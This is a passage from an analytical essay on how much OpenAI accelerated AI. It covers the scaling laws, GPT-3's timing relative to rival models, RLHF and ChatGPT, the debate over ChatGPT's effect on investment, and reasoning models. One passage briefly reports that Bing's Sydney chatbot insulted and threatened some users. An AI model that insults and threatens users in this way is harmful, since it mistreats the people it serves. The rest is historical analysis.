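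The team also calculated how to spend a growing compute budget, *C*. The best model size rises as *C*^0.73 and the amount of data as only *C*^0.27, so with ten times the compute, a lab should build a model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a larger model learns more from each token, so it needs fewer tokens to reach the same loss. This is why model size should grow faster than data, even though the exponent relating loss to data is larger than the one relating loss to parameters. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that training a large model and stopping early would take 65% less compute than the usual practice of training a smaller one until it had almost stopped improving.

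For GPT-3's budget of about 3,640 petaflop/s-days, their formulas recommend a model with roughly 300 to 500 billion parameters, depending on how much text it processes in each step. By its own rule, then, OpenAI was being slightly cautious. (DeepMind's Chinchilla later showed that the rule put too much into size and too little into data.)

OpenAI could afford only one attempt at training GPT-3, which made a reliable forecast particularly valuable. It had used small, cheap experiments to predict roughly what loss to expect from the expensive run. Brown and colleagues later found that a bug had left some test questions in the training data, but they reported the problem instead of fixing it because retraining would have cost too much.

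Kaplan's team still did not know whether a lower loss would make a model better at useful tasks. They also noticed that their equations would contradict each other at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, so the trend had to fail by then. GPT-3's compute budget fell within that range. But the trend continued almost unchanged for another two orders of magnitude of compute, and the lower loss did improve results on most tasks.

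Other researchers had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same models. Turing-NLG was twice the size of its predecessor, Nvidia's Megatron, but only 1.5% better on LAMBADA. Brown's team quoted critics who argued from this that increasing hardware and data by orders of magnitude "is not the path forward".

### Others had found the pattern first

Several groups discovered the scaling laws independently. In December 2017, Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu published similar curves in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They used about 50 years of GPU time to train models for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. In all four areas, the error fell as a power of the amount of training data, with exponents between 0.07 and 0.35. Better model designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper. In September 2019, Jonathan Rosenfeld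 and colleagues published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, which predicts error from model size and data size together. Kaplan's team acknowledged that their own equation was similar.

OpenAI may have got some of its confidence from Baidu. Dario Amodei worked on speech recognition there before he joined Google and then OpenAI, and Hestness and colleagues cite results he published with others at Baidu as an earlier example of error falling as a power of the amount of data. At OpenAI he guided the work on scaling laws and helped lead the GPT-3 project.

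So the scaling laws would have been discovered without OpenAI. But although Baidu knew by 2017 that larger models trained on more data would improve predictably, it didn't announce a language model larger than GPT-3 until December 2021. Part of the explanation may be that Baidu's results were a reason to collect more data, because its team found that the best model size grows more slowly than the amount of data. Kaplan's team at OpenAI found that it grows faster, which favored building a huge model.

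### The argument from conviction

The scaling hypothesis is the view that making simple neural networks much larger, and training them on more data with more compute, is enough for large gains in general ability. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, argued in the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* that OpenAI got to GPT-3 first because its leaders believed this and their rivals did not. In Branwen's view, Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people but lacked "the courage of their convictions".

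He had a different explanation for each rival. Google Brain, he thought, was too practical to fund such a speculative project and preferred work that could improve products like Google Translate. DeepMind believed in large models but expected to need the right algorithm for each part of intelligence, so it planned to invent them one by one over a decade or two. It also had secure funding from Google, so it didn't need to gamble. OpenAI was smaller and poorer and could not win by DeepMind's method, so it lost little by betting everything on size. If the bet succeeded, the results would attract money for a larger one.

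The best support for this view is how little GPT-3 cost. Branwen put the final training run at around $5 million at list prices, not counting the research that led up to it. By OpenAI's estimates, GPT-3 took only about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind had trained to play Go two and a half years earlier.

Branwen also pointed out that by 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, nobody else had published a dense model larger than the 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG. (A dense model uses all of its parameters for every word.) This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a lab that decided to copy GPT-3 in June would have had to collect the text, write the software and reserve thousands of chips before it could begin training, and could hardly have published anything by October.

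DeepMind trained Gopher, a dense model with 280 billion parameters, in November and December 2020, but did not disclose it for another year. Branwen had overestimated how stubborn OpenAI's competitors would be, predicting that they would not admit their mistake until it was too late. In May 2022, his *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* reported that several organisations had built their own versions of GPT-3 and that DeepMind and Google Brain were now making scale a priority.

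But DeepMind's quick change of course makes the rest of his argument more convincing. If it could train a larger model within seven months of seeing GPT-3, it had probably been able to train one before. It had lacked a reason to think the result would be worth having, and OpenAI supplied one. People well informed about AI were surprised too. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) describes a workshop on GPT-3 where participants found it remarkable that the model's new abilities came just from greater size and more data.

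### The models before and after

The dates allow a rough test of how much the field depended on GPT-3. Most developers don't reveal when they trained a model, so the publication date usually gives only the latest date by which it could have been trained.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Published | Relation to GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | Google | 11 billion | October 2019 | Independent |
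| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion | February 2020 | Independent, but similar to GPT-2 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 | |
| GShard | Google | 600 billion (sparse) | June 2020 | Independent |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 200 billion | April 2021 | Response |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs, Israel | 178 billion | August 2021 | Response |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | October 2021 | Partly a response |
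| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2021 (trained a year earlier) | Probably a response |
| PaLM | Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | Partly a response |

GShard doesn't show that Google was as committed to size as OpenAI, even though it had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3 and appeared only a month later. GShard was sparse (a mixture-of-experts model), so it took much less compute to train than a dense model with as many parameters. Branwen dismissed sparse models as many shallow networks glued together. GShard also did nothing except translate.

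He was probably too dismissive. DeepSeek-R1 and many other leading models of the past two years are sparse, though he argues they have little in common with early sparse models. Google published a sparse language model with 1.6 trillion parameters in January 2021. If OpenAI had never existed, the first very large general-purpose language model might have been sparse.

The dense models published after GPT-3 look much more like copies. *PanGu-α* (2021) cites GPT-3 as its example of what such models can do, and describes a Chinese equivalent that Huawei and its partners trained on 2,048 of Huawei's own chips. Jurassic-1 was almost exactly GPT-3's size. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, as many as GPT-3, and in *Scaling Language Models* they credited GPT-3 with achieving the gains that scaling laws had predicted. Megatron-Turing NLG is harder to classify,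 because Microsoft and Nvidia were both building large models before GPT-3. By 2022, Google also had its own reasons to build PaLM.

In March 2021, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) still called GPT-3 the largest known dense language model. OpenAI's public lead in size therefore lasted eleven months, until PanGu-α. Its real lead over DeepMind was about seven months. DeepMind and PanGu-α's developers had both read OpenAI's paper, so neither figure shows how much later models of this size would have appeared without it.

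The trend before GPT-3 gives a second estimate. Outside OpenAI, the largest dense language model grew from BERT's 340 million parameters in October 2018 to Turing-NLG's 17 billion in February 2020, a fifty-fold increase in 16 months. At that pace, somebody would have reached 175 billion around the end of November 2020, six months after OpenAI did. But growth was slowing. Megatron already had 8.3 billion parameters in September 2019, so the record only doubled in the five months before Turing-NLG. If it had kept doubling at that rate, a model of GPT-3's size would have appeared in the middle of 2021, about a year after GPT-3.

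These calculations are very rough because they rest on only three models. Both assume that companies would have kept multiplying their budgets, even though the returns had begun to look poor and a run costing millions needs senior approval. OpenAI had also contributed to the trend, since Megatron and Turing-NLG resembled GPT-2. For both reasons, the true delay would probably have been longer than six months to a year.

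Google did have one reason of its own to keep building larger language models. In January 2020, before GPT-3 appeared, it published Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and reported that people found its conversation more sensible as its loss fell. Lower loss therefore went with an improvement that users would notice. Google announced Meena's successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and the largest version had 137 billion parameters. Nobody outside Google can say how large LaMDA would have been without GPT-3, but Google is very unlikely to have stopped at a model of Meena's size. The most reasonable guess seems to be that, without GPT-3, a similar model would have appeared one to three years later.

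### How fast training runs grew

Training compute is a broader measure than parameter count. Cottier and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's largest training run grew about a millionfold in six years, or tenfold a year, while the average for notable AI systems grew about four thousandfold, or fourfold a year. Google's largest run grew ten-millionfold over eleven years, or a little over fourfold a year.

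Much of OpenAI's growth was catching up, so these figures don't show on their own that it sped up the rest of the field. Google's labs had led in compute for most of the 2010s, and a newcomer that starts with small experiments can multiply its compute quickly. Meta's largest training run also grew about a millionfold in six years, when Meta was not trying to build AGI, so an ordinary technology company could evidently grow rapidly too.

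Meta was always behind, though. Cottier and colleagues found that it came closest to the frontier in May 2022, when its largest run used a sixth of the compute of the frontier run. That month Meta released OPT-175B, a deliberate imitation of GPT-3, two years after the original. Meta increased its compute as fast as OpenAI but was never the first to reach a new scale. The data cover only public runs, and a secret model at Google or Meta would change the comparison.

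GPT-3 hardly raised the record for compute, since it used only twice as much as AlphaGo Zero. It mattered because it moved the largest budgets from games to language. The record then rose quickly, and less than three years later GPT-4 took about 60 times as much compute as GPT-3. OpenAI first changed which kind of AI was advancing and then probably sped up progress too, because companies had a much better reason to spend on a model that could write and answer questions than on one that could play Go.

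### Money, chips and people

Microsoft deserves some of the credit for GPT-3. It invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and supplied the cluster used to train the model. OpenAI had set up a for-profit subsidiary that year because donations could not pay for the computing it wanted. Without Microsoft or a similar backer, GPT-3 would probably have come later or been smaller.

But Microsoft's money does not explain why GPT-3 came from OpenAI. Microsoft had its own language-model team, with access to the same kind of hardware and some of the best software for training large models. Three months before GPT-3, that team published Turing-NLG, which was a tenth of the size. Microsoft paid for both projects, and the one run by believers in scaling produced the larger model. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of AI offers, though Microsoft's researchers also had products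 to support and may have had a smaller share of the chips.

Cheaper chips explain even less of the timing. GPT-3 trained on Nvidia's V100, on sale since 2017, and DeepMind trained the larger Gopher on a type of chip Google introduced in 2018. Chips did not become ten times cheaper between February and May 2020. Falling costs matter more for the counterfactual, because they limit how long the delay could have lasted. Branwen cites an estimate by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown that the cost of reaching a given performance halves every 16 months. On that estimate, a model that cost $5 million in early 2020 would cost about $1 million three years later, so somebody would eventually train one even without much conviction.

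Talent is the hardest explanation to separate from the others. Sutskever and Amodei had both worked at Google, and might have argued for larger models there if they had stayed. But Google already employed many people who could have built GPT-3, including several inventors of the transformer. OpenAI also brought in people from outside the field. Jared Kaplan was a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, and the scaling laws look like a physicist's work. He and his colleagues compared them to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas without the details of its individual molecules. OpenAI's advantage was probably that it gathered people who took scaling seriously and let them use most of its compute to pursue it.

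### Would ChatGPT have come three to seven years later?

The longest specific estimate of the delay comes from the 2023 forum debate about OpenAI described earlier. The participant who thought progress depended mainly on insights guessed that, without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have arrived three to seven years after ChatGPT's actual release in November 2022, or between late 2025 and late 2029.

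The estimate rests on OpenAI's decisions to scale GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and to invest in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate more highly. The participant believed that few organisations could have tried either, and that even fewer would have done so soon. They chose ChatGPT as the milestone because, after a success like that, building better language models would be obvious to everyone. They called the figure a rough, low-confidence guess and asked for better estimates. Another participant thought Google had been only about six months away from releasing similar products.

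The dates above support a delay of one to three years for the first decision. The delay for the second depends heavily on which labs we imagine missing. Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind developed an influential form of RLHF together in 2017, so DeepMind would have had some of the expertise even if OpenAI had then closed. Google also published FLAN, a model trained to follow written instructions, in September 2021, a few months before OpenAI described its own instruction-following models. FLAN came after GPT-3 and was probably influenced by it, but it shows that Google was working on the same problem.

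The two delays would also have overlapped, because Google was building chatbots before GPT-3 existed and would not have waited for a model that large before trying to make them more helpful. Three years is therefore a plausible total, particularly if Google had remained reluctant to release what it built.

An estimate of seven years is very hard to defend. If costs had kept halving every 16 months, a model like GPT-3 would have cost about $240,000 to train by late 2025 and about $30,000 by late 2029. With fewer people working on language models, efficiency would have improved more slowly, so training would have cost more than this. But even at ten times these prices, the estimate is right only if, for most of a decade, no company, university or government would have spent a few hundred thousand dollars to find out what a larger language model could do.

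## ChatGPT: a product release and the money that followed

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free web page where anyone could talk to a language model. It contained little new science, and developers had been paying to use models from the same series, GPT-3.5, since March. If ChatGPT sped up AI, it did so mainly by showing investors, executives and the public what such models could already do, which brought in money. How much time that saved depends on how soon somebody else would have shown them the same thing. Several other companies already had chatbots, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, so without ChatGPT this would probably have taken only months longer, though without OpenAI the delay could have been much greater.

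### How people's ratings train a chatbot

A language model fresh from pretraining simply continues whatever text a user types. A question may lead to an answer or to five more questions, because both patterns are common on the web. RLHF makes useful answers more likely. People compare two of the model's answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score *r* that predicts those choices:

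P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the chance to 73%. The language model then writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that score well. They also penalise it for moving too far from the original model, because otherwise it drifts into strange text that the reward model overrates. Since the reward model replaces human raters during most of the training, the developers need only a modest number of human comparisons.

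In June 2017, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei at OpenAI published a paper on the method, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with Jan Leike, Shane Legg and others at DeepMind. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human comparisons, which one person made in less than an hour.

Christiano told the history in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). Before 2017, he wrote, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements. For safety reasons, he wanted a simple way to make AI systems do what people want, partly so that researchers could study how that method fails. He tried a language-model version in mid-2017, but it used LSTMs and didn't look good enough to scale up. The larger team that Geoffrey Irving built at OpenAI in 2018 finished its first language-model project in 2019.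 Irving later moved to DeepMind.

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained this way to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of what GPT-3's pretraining took. So a lab that already had a large model could use the published method to turn it into a helpful assistant with fairly little extra compute.

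### Chatbots before ChatGPT

At least six other chatbots built on large language models existed by November 2022.

| Chatbot | Developer | Announced | Public access before ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meena | Google | January 2020 | None |
| LaMDA | Google | May 2021 | Restricted demonstrations in an app, from August 2022 |
| BlenderBot 3 | Meta | August 2022 | Anyone in the United States |
| Character.AI | A start-up of the same name | September 2022 | Anyone |
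| Sparrow | DeepMind | September 2022 | None |
| Claude | Anthropic | March 2023 | None |

Google had the earliest of these and the most to lose. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2023 that two of its researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed the company to let outsiders use Meena. Executives refused several times, at least once because the program fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left with De Freitas in 2021 to found Character.AI. In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, claimed publicly that LaMDA was sentient, which probably made the company more reluctant to release it. CNBC reported that two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, chief executive Sundar Pichai and research head Jeff Dean told staff that Google had similar technology, but that a chatbot's mistakes would damage Google's reputation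 more than a start-up's.

Meta did release its chatbot, BlenderBot 3, but it drew little interest. Reporters got it to insult Mark Zuckerberg and repeat conspiracy theories, yet most people who tried it found it dull. The *Washington Post* reported that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring because Meta had made it safe. In mid-November 2022, Meta released a demo of Galactica, a language model for scientists, and took it down after three days because it wrote convincing nonsense.

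DeepMind's Sparrow was closer to ChatGPT in method because DeepMind trained it with RLHF. It also had 23 rules to follow, such as not pretending to be human, and people who tried to make it break one succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind described Sparrow as a research model, and Demis Hassabis told *Time* in January 2023 that the company was considering a private test release that year. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race.

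In May 2022 Gwern Branwen expected this caution to last. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* he predicted that for the next two years the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give users direct access to their models, and would use them behind the scenes to improve search results. He later called this his most important wrong prediction. As evidence about the counterfactual, it has a big advantage over most later writing because he made it without knowing about ChatGPT.

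ChatGPT's success is hard to attribute to its underlying model. GPT-3.5 had been available for eight months to anyone willing to sign up for a developer tool, and had caused no panic at Google. On 28 November 2022 OpenAI gave developers a new version, text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Few people outside the field noticed. Two days later it released ChatGPT, and more than a million people signed up within five days. Two days is too short to compare the two releases fairly, but the muted response to GPT-3.5 over the previous eight months suggests that ChatGPT's free, simple chat page made a great deal of difference.

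### Google is alarmed, and Microsoft is ready

ChatGPT reached about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, according to a UBS estimate that Reuters reported. The bank's analysts could not recall a consumer internet service that had grown faster in the previous 20 years.

Google had already reacted. The *New York Times* reported on 21 December 2022 that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that Pichai had redirected several teams to work on AI products. Pichai later said he had not issued a code red himself. In January the newspaper reported that the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had come back to review its AI plans. On 6 February 2023 Google announced Bard, a chatbot that ran on a small version of LaMDA. An advertisement for Bard contained a mistake about a space telescope, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in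 a day. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March, sixteen weeks after ChatGPT's release. In China, Baidu had presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, five days earlier.

On 20 April Pichai announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge, and wrote that combining them would significantly accelerate Google's progress in AI. Branwen attributes the merger directly to ChatGPT. He says DeepMind also stopped work on Gato, a single model that could play games, control a robot arm and hold a conversation, because it had to build Gemini, a rival to ChatGPT. Branwen is an outsider and somewhat overstates the case, since DeepMind published a robot-control system based on Gato that June. But Google clearly did respond in part by moving people from other research to language models, which speeds up chatbots but not necessarily AI as a whole.

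Microsoft, by contrast, had most of its plans under way before ChatGPT existed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in October 2022 that Microsoft and OpenAI were in advanced talks about new funding. On 23 January 2023 Microsoft announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI, which Bloomberg and others put at $10 billion. Microsoft's search engine, Bing, gained a chatbot on 7 February 2023. Jordi Ribas, who led the engineering, wrote that month that OpenAI had shown Microsoft its next model, GPT-4, the previous summer and that his team had started work on it then. ChatGPT's popularity may have raised the price Microsoft paid or hurried the Bing launch, but it was not what led Microsoft to put a chatbot into Bing.

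Satya Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google dance. Even if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, Google would still have faced Microsoft's search engine with its GPT-4 chatbot, perhaps only ten weeks later than it faced ChatGPT.

OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and did little to advertise it. A few months later, it asked forecasters how its choices in releasing GPT-4 might speed up the race between labs. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months and publicised the model more quietly than it had GPT-3. OpenAI published this in GPT-4's system card, a document about the model's risks. It added that recent releases had shown that quiet publicity can do little to limit acceleration when people can try a new ability for themselves. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without the extra delay.

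### The argument over $10 billion

The most detailed public attempt to quantify ChatGPT's effect took place in the comments under Christiano's post in early 2023. His main opponent was Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, a forum used by many people who worry about AI's dangers. Branwen also took part. Neither Christiano nor Habryka was neutral, since Christiano was defending several years of his own work and Habryka had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models.

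Christiano argued that RLHF made little difference to how profitable AI was. He said that imitation learning, in which a model copies good answers that people have written, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to them. In a footnote he added long afterwards, he guessed "wildly" that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He thought this probably put him among the 100 people who had most accelerated AI, though not the top ten.

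Habryka found this baffling so soon after ChatGPT, which he thought differed from GPT-3 mainly in its use of RLHF. He estimated that ChatGPT alone, by setting off an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value, had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF. He also argued that nobody else had been about to do the same, because the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up RLHF was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI.

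Christiano replied that the public had badly underestimated language models and was bound to correct this soon, at the latest when OpenAI released GPT-4. He attributed ChatGPT's success to its conversational format and easy access, and thought a version trained only on good example dialogues would have done about as well. His more general objection to Habryka's method was that if ChatGPT, GPT-3, the transformer, Microsoft's willingness to invest and Google's decision not to scale up sooner each get full credit, their effects add up to far more than the total change in investment.

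Habryka then showed how he had reached $10 billion:

1. Total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, counting spending inside companies such as Google.
2. Investment varies by about 50% from year to year, and about half of that variation depends on which products succeed. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain.
3. ChatGPT needed to account for only 8% to 20% of that amount to be worth $10 billion, and it was by far the biggest AI product in years.

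After this, Christiano and Habryka were much closer to agreement. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, and was happy to accept an increase of 2% to 5%. He thought such an increase would bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he estimated that ChatGPT's release brought AGI forward by one to four weeks.

Habryka's final estimate was eight to sixteen weeks. He thought much of the new money would go directly into building AGI, so each dollar would speed it up three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment. He also allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had greatly intensified the race between companies. Apart from timing, he worried that AI would become harder to regulate with Google and Microsoft both committed to it.

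The estimates differ by a factor of about four to eight, and both are well under half a year. The formula for converting resources into time gives even smaller numbers for the money alone. A lasting rise of 2% to 5% in effective compute saves two to five days. Multiplying the larger percentage by five, as Habryka's weighting allows, gives a 25% rise, which saves about three and a half weeks. Most of his eight to sixteen weeks must therefore come from the race, which neither of them tried to model.

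Another commenter thought Habryka's total for investment was far too high, and suggested $50 billion for four large companies combined. If each had spent $50 billion on AI in 2023, with two dollars going to equipment for every dollar of salary, each would have had to employ about 55,000 people on it. That is a good objection to the total, but it doesn't support Christiano's argument, because if the whole field spent only $50 billion, an extra $10 billion would be a 20% rise.

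### How much of it was RLHF?

Habryka and Christiano never agreed on this, and they soon had a new case to argue about. In February 2023 Bing's chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, insulted and threatened some of its users. Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that if Branwen was right, the comparison with ChatGPT showed that RLHF determined whether a company could sell the product. Another commenter blamed careless training, because OpenAI's older model and an early version of LaMDA were trained without RLHF and did not repeat themselves the way Sydney did.

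Habryka identifies a weakness in Christiano's case. A chatbot's average answer may be nearly as good without RLHF, but a large company cares about the chatbot's worst answers, and Meta and Google had held back or withdrawn systems for that reason. The evidence from Sydney is weak, though, because it depends on a guess about how Microsoft trained Sydney, and because Microsoft kept it running with tighter limits.

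Habryka was wrong that only OpenAI and Anthropic were using RLHF. DeepMind had described Sparrow, which was trained with it, two months before ChatGPT's release. He could reply that Sparrow came from the same small circle of people, because Irving led that work and had run the team at OpenAI. But DeepMind had also helped to invent the method in 2017, and anyone could read about InstructGPT. The rest of the industry would very probably have adopted RLHF, or something like it, within a year or two of having models worth selling.

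Christiano also made an argument that applies to ChatGPT as a whole. If a lab avoids making its models useful, people will keep underestimating them, and investment will start lower but rise faster once they find out. He thought this would cancel most of the time gained by holding back. The argument is plausible for a delay of a few months, since the models would keep improving and the shock would be larger. It is less plausible for a long delay, because companies can't instantly build the data centres and chip factories that they didn't start three years earlier.

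### Was Google six months away?

The guess that Google had been about six months from its own release comes from the forum debate about OpenAI described earlier. Andrew Critch, a researcher concerned with AI's risks to human survival, started that debate with *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). Critch argued that OpenAI had reduced those risks on balance, because its products were useful and flawed enough to give the public something concrete to discuss. The participant who made the six-month guess partly agreed, saying that people might never have noticed how fast AI was moving if Google and others had released similar products slowly, one at a time.

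That participant also passed on an objection, raised in a private discussion, that OpenAI deserves no credit for alarming the public, because some product would eventually have done so at about the same stage of AI development. The race that followed ChatGPT, on this view, might not have happened otherwise. It is odd to treat only the alarm as inevitable, because ChatGPT's release caused both. A different product that shocked the public would presumably have shocked Google's competitors as well.

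Bard took less than four months, but Google built it in a hurry because of ChatGPT, so it can't be used to check the guess. It shows only that Google could release a chatbot within four months once it wanted to. Google had been able to do that since Meena, but chose not to for almost three years.

Google's actions in the autumn of 2022 are better evidence. It had let small groups of Americans try LaMDA since August, in three tightly limited demonstrations, and DeepMind was considering a private test of Sparrow. Both suggest that access would have widened slowly during 2023, not that Google was about to release a general chatbot to everyone. Its most capable language model, PaLM, had existed since at least April 2022, but Google did not offer it even to developers until March 2023.

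The *New York Times* reported in February 2023 that OpenAI's executives had planned to wait for GPT-4, but in mid-November 2022 told staff to release a chatbot with an older model within a couple of weeks. Some of them feared that a rival would release one first. They may have been thinking of Anthropic more than Google, though competitors tend to imagine that their rivals are close behind.

Six months is therefore a reasonable guess for a world where OpenAI exists and Google has to respond to GPT-4 in Bing. Without OpenAI, Google would have had much less reason to hurry. A chatbot that answers questions directly leaves less room for the ads that fund Google's search engine. No other company had both a comparable model and a strong wish to sell it, except perhaps Character.AI, whose chatbots people used mostly for entertainment.

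### Spending and training compute, before and after

The table shows the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, which has been very large since 2022. The figures up to 2024 are rounded totals from the companies' own reports, the 2025 total is from Tom's Hardware, and the last row uses the plans that Fortune reported in October 2026. The right-hand column shows what spending would be if it continued to grow at its 2019 to 2022 rate, about 27% a year.

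| Year | Capital spending | If earlier growth had continued |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $75 billion | |
| 2022 | $155 billion | |
| 2023 | $155 billion | $200 billion |
| 2024 | $250 billion | $250 billion |
| 2025 | $410 billion | $320 billion |
| 2026 (planned) | Up to $740 billion | $410 billion |

Total spending did not rise in the year after ChatGPT's release, and in 2024 it only returned to its earlier trend. It went well above the trend in 2025 and 2026, but by then the companies had many newer reasons to spend, including their own sales of AI services.

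These totals don't show how the companies' purchases changed. Amazon built a huge number of warehouses during the pandemic and then cut back, while spending on AI chips rose steeply. Sales figures from Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, are a better guide to the timing. Its data-centre revenue was $4.3 billion in the three months to April 2023 and $10.3 billion in the next three. Over the whole financial year to January 2024, it rose to $47.5 billion from $15 billion the year before. If ChatGPT was responsible for even a third of that increase, Habryka's $10 billion was about right for the first year and too low for the years that followed.

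But the money bought less extra computing than one would expect from these numbers. Factories could not increase production fast enough to meet demand, so Nvidia could charge more. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, rose from 57% to 73% in that year.

The compute used in the largest training runs did not grow faster after ChatGPT's release. It rose 60-fold in the 34 months from GPT-3 to GPT-4, or a little over fourfold a year. ChatGPT did not contribute to that growth, because OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, 25 times as many as GPT-4. That is just under fourfold growth a year over the 28 months between the two models' releases.

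The money that followed ChatGPT may have sped up AI by keeping training compute growing at its old rate when growth would otherwise have slowed. Fourfold growth gets much harder to pay for every year. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, and The Information reported that OpenAI's revenue for all of 2022 was about $28 million. A training run 25 times larger would have been very hard to justify to investors without paying customers. A graph of training compute can't show whether the money had this effect, because it would show the same straight line if the money had made no difference.

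Looking only at the largest training runs also leaves out the chips that labs use for experiments and for serving customers, which took much of the new spending. More experiments can speed up progress even if no single run gets larger.

### Why later spending doesn't prove ChatGPT caused it

Spending on AI chips would have risen in 2023 even without ChatGPT. Nvidia had started shipping the H100, a much faster chip than its predecessor, in the autumn of 2022, and large customers usually buy more when a new generation arrives. GPT-4 came out fifteen weeks after ChatGPT, so quarterly sales can't show which of the two led companies to order.

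Investors had also become excited about AI before ChatGPT appeared. Image generators such as OpenAI's DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion had attracted millions of users over the summer of 2022. Stable Diffusion used a method from university researchers in Munich. In October its backer, Stability AI, raised $101 million, and Jasper, which sold a writing tool built on GPT-3, raised $125 million. Investors valued each company at $1 billion or more.

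Something else would therefore have set off the boom, and the candidates depend on what we remove from the history. If OpenAI had done everything except release ChatGPT, the obvious trigger is GPT-4, through Bing in February 2023 or on its own in March. Branwen also suggests GPT-4, or the appealing personality of Claude 3 about a year later. He points out that nobody inside or outside OpenAI foresaw that a slightly better InstructGPT with a convenient web page would start the boom, so people should be modest about predicting what would have happened without it. Bing might have flopped, especially given how Sydney behaved, but a model as good as GPT-4 could hardly have stayed obscure for long. A fair guess is that the surge of investment would have come three to nine months later.

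Delaying investment by that long would have delayed capabilities by much less, because the labs were already training their next models and spending would have caught up later. By the earlier calculation, even permanently doubling the field's effective compute would save only about two and a half months. If better methods depend on compute for experiments, as one of the models described earlier assumes, permanently doubling the supply of chips would eventually save about five and a half months. A temporary boost would save less. Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks and Habryka's of eight to sixteen are therefore both believable, though Christiano's is perhaps a little low because he expected much less new money than arrived.

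Those estimates cover only the release of ChatGPT. If OpenAI had never existed, GPT-4, Bing's chatbot and very probably Claude would not have existed either. Image generators would have drawn some money into AI, and Character.AI or a bolder team at Google might eventually have shown the public what language models could do. But a cautious company with no rival could have held back a good model for a year or more, which is a reason to expect a delay closer to three years than one.

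## Reasoning models: OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a long chain of steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024. Capabilities have since risen about twice as fast as before, the clearest measured change of pace in any of these cases. But other companies followed within months, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and described its training method. OpenAI probably brought reasoning models forward by six months to a year, a much smaller effect than the speed-up might suggest.

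### How developers train a reasoning model

R1's training is the best documented. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from a large model fresh from pretraining and gave it problems whose answers a computer could check, such as maths exercises with a numerical answer or programming tasks with test cases. The model wrote 16 attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, with a separate reward for using the required format. The researchers then scored each attempt against the other 15:

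*A* = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation

Here *r* is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of all 16 rewards. If four attempts are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the text of high-scoring attempts more likely and that of low-scoring ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problem.

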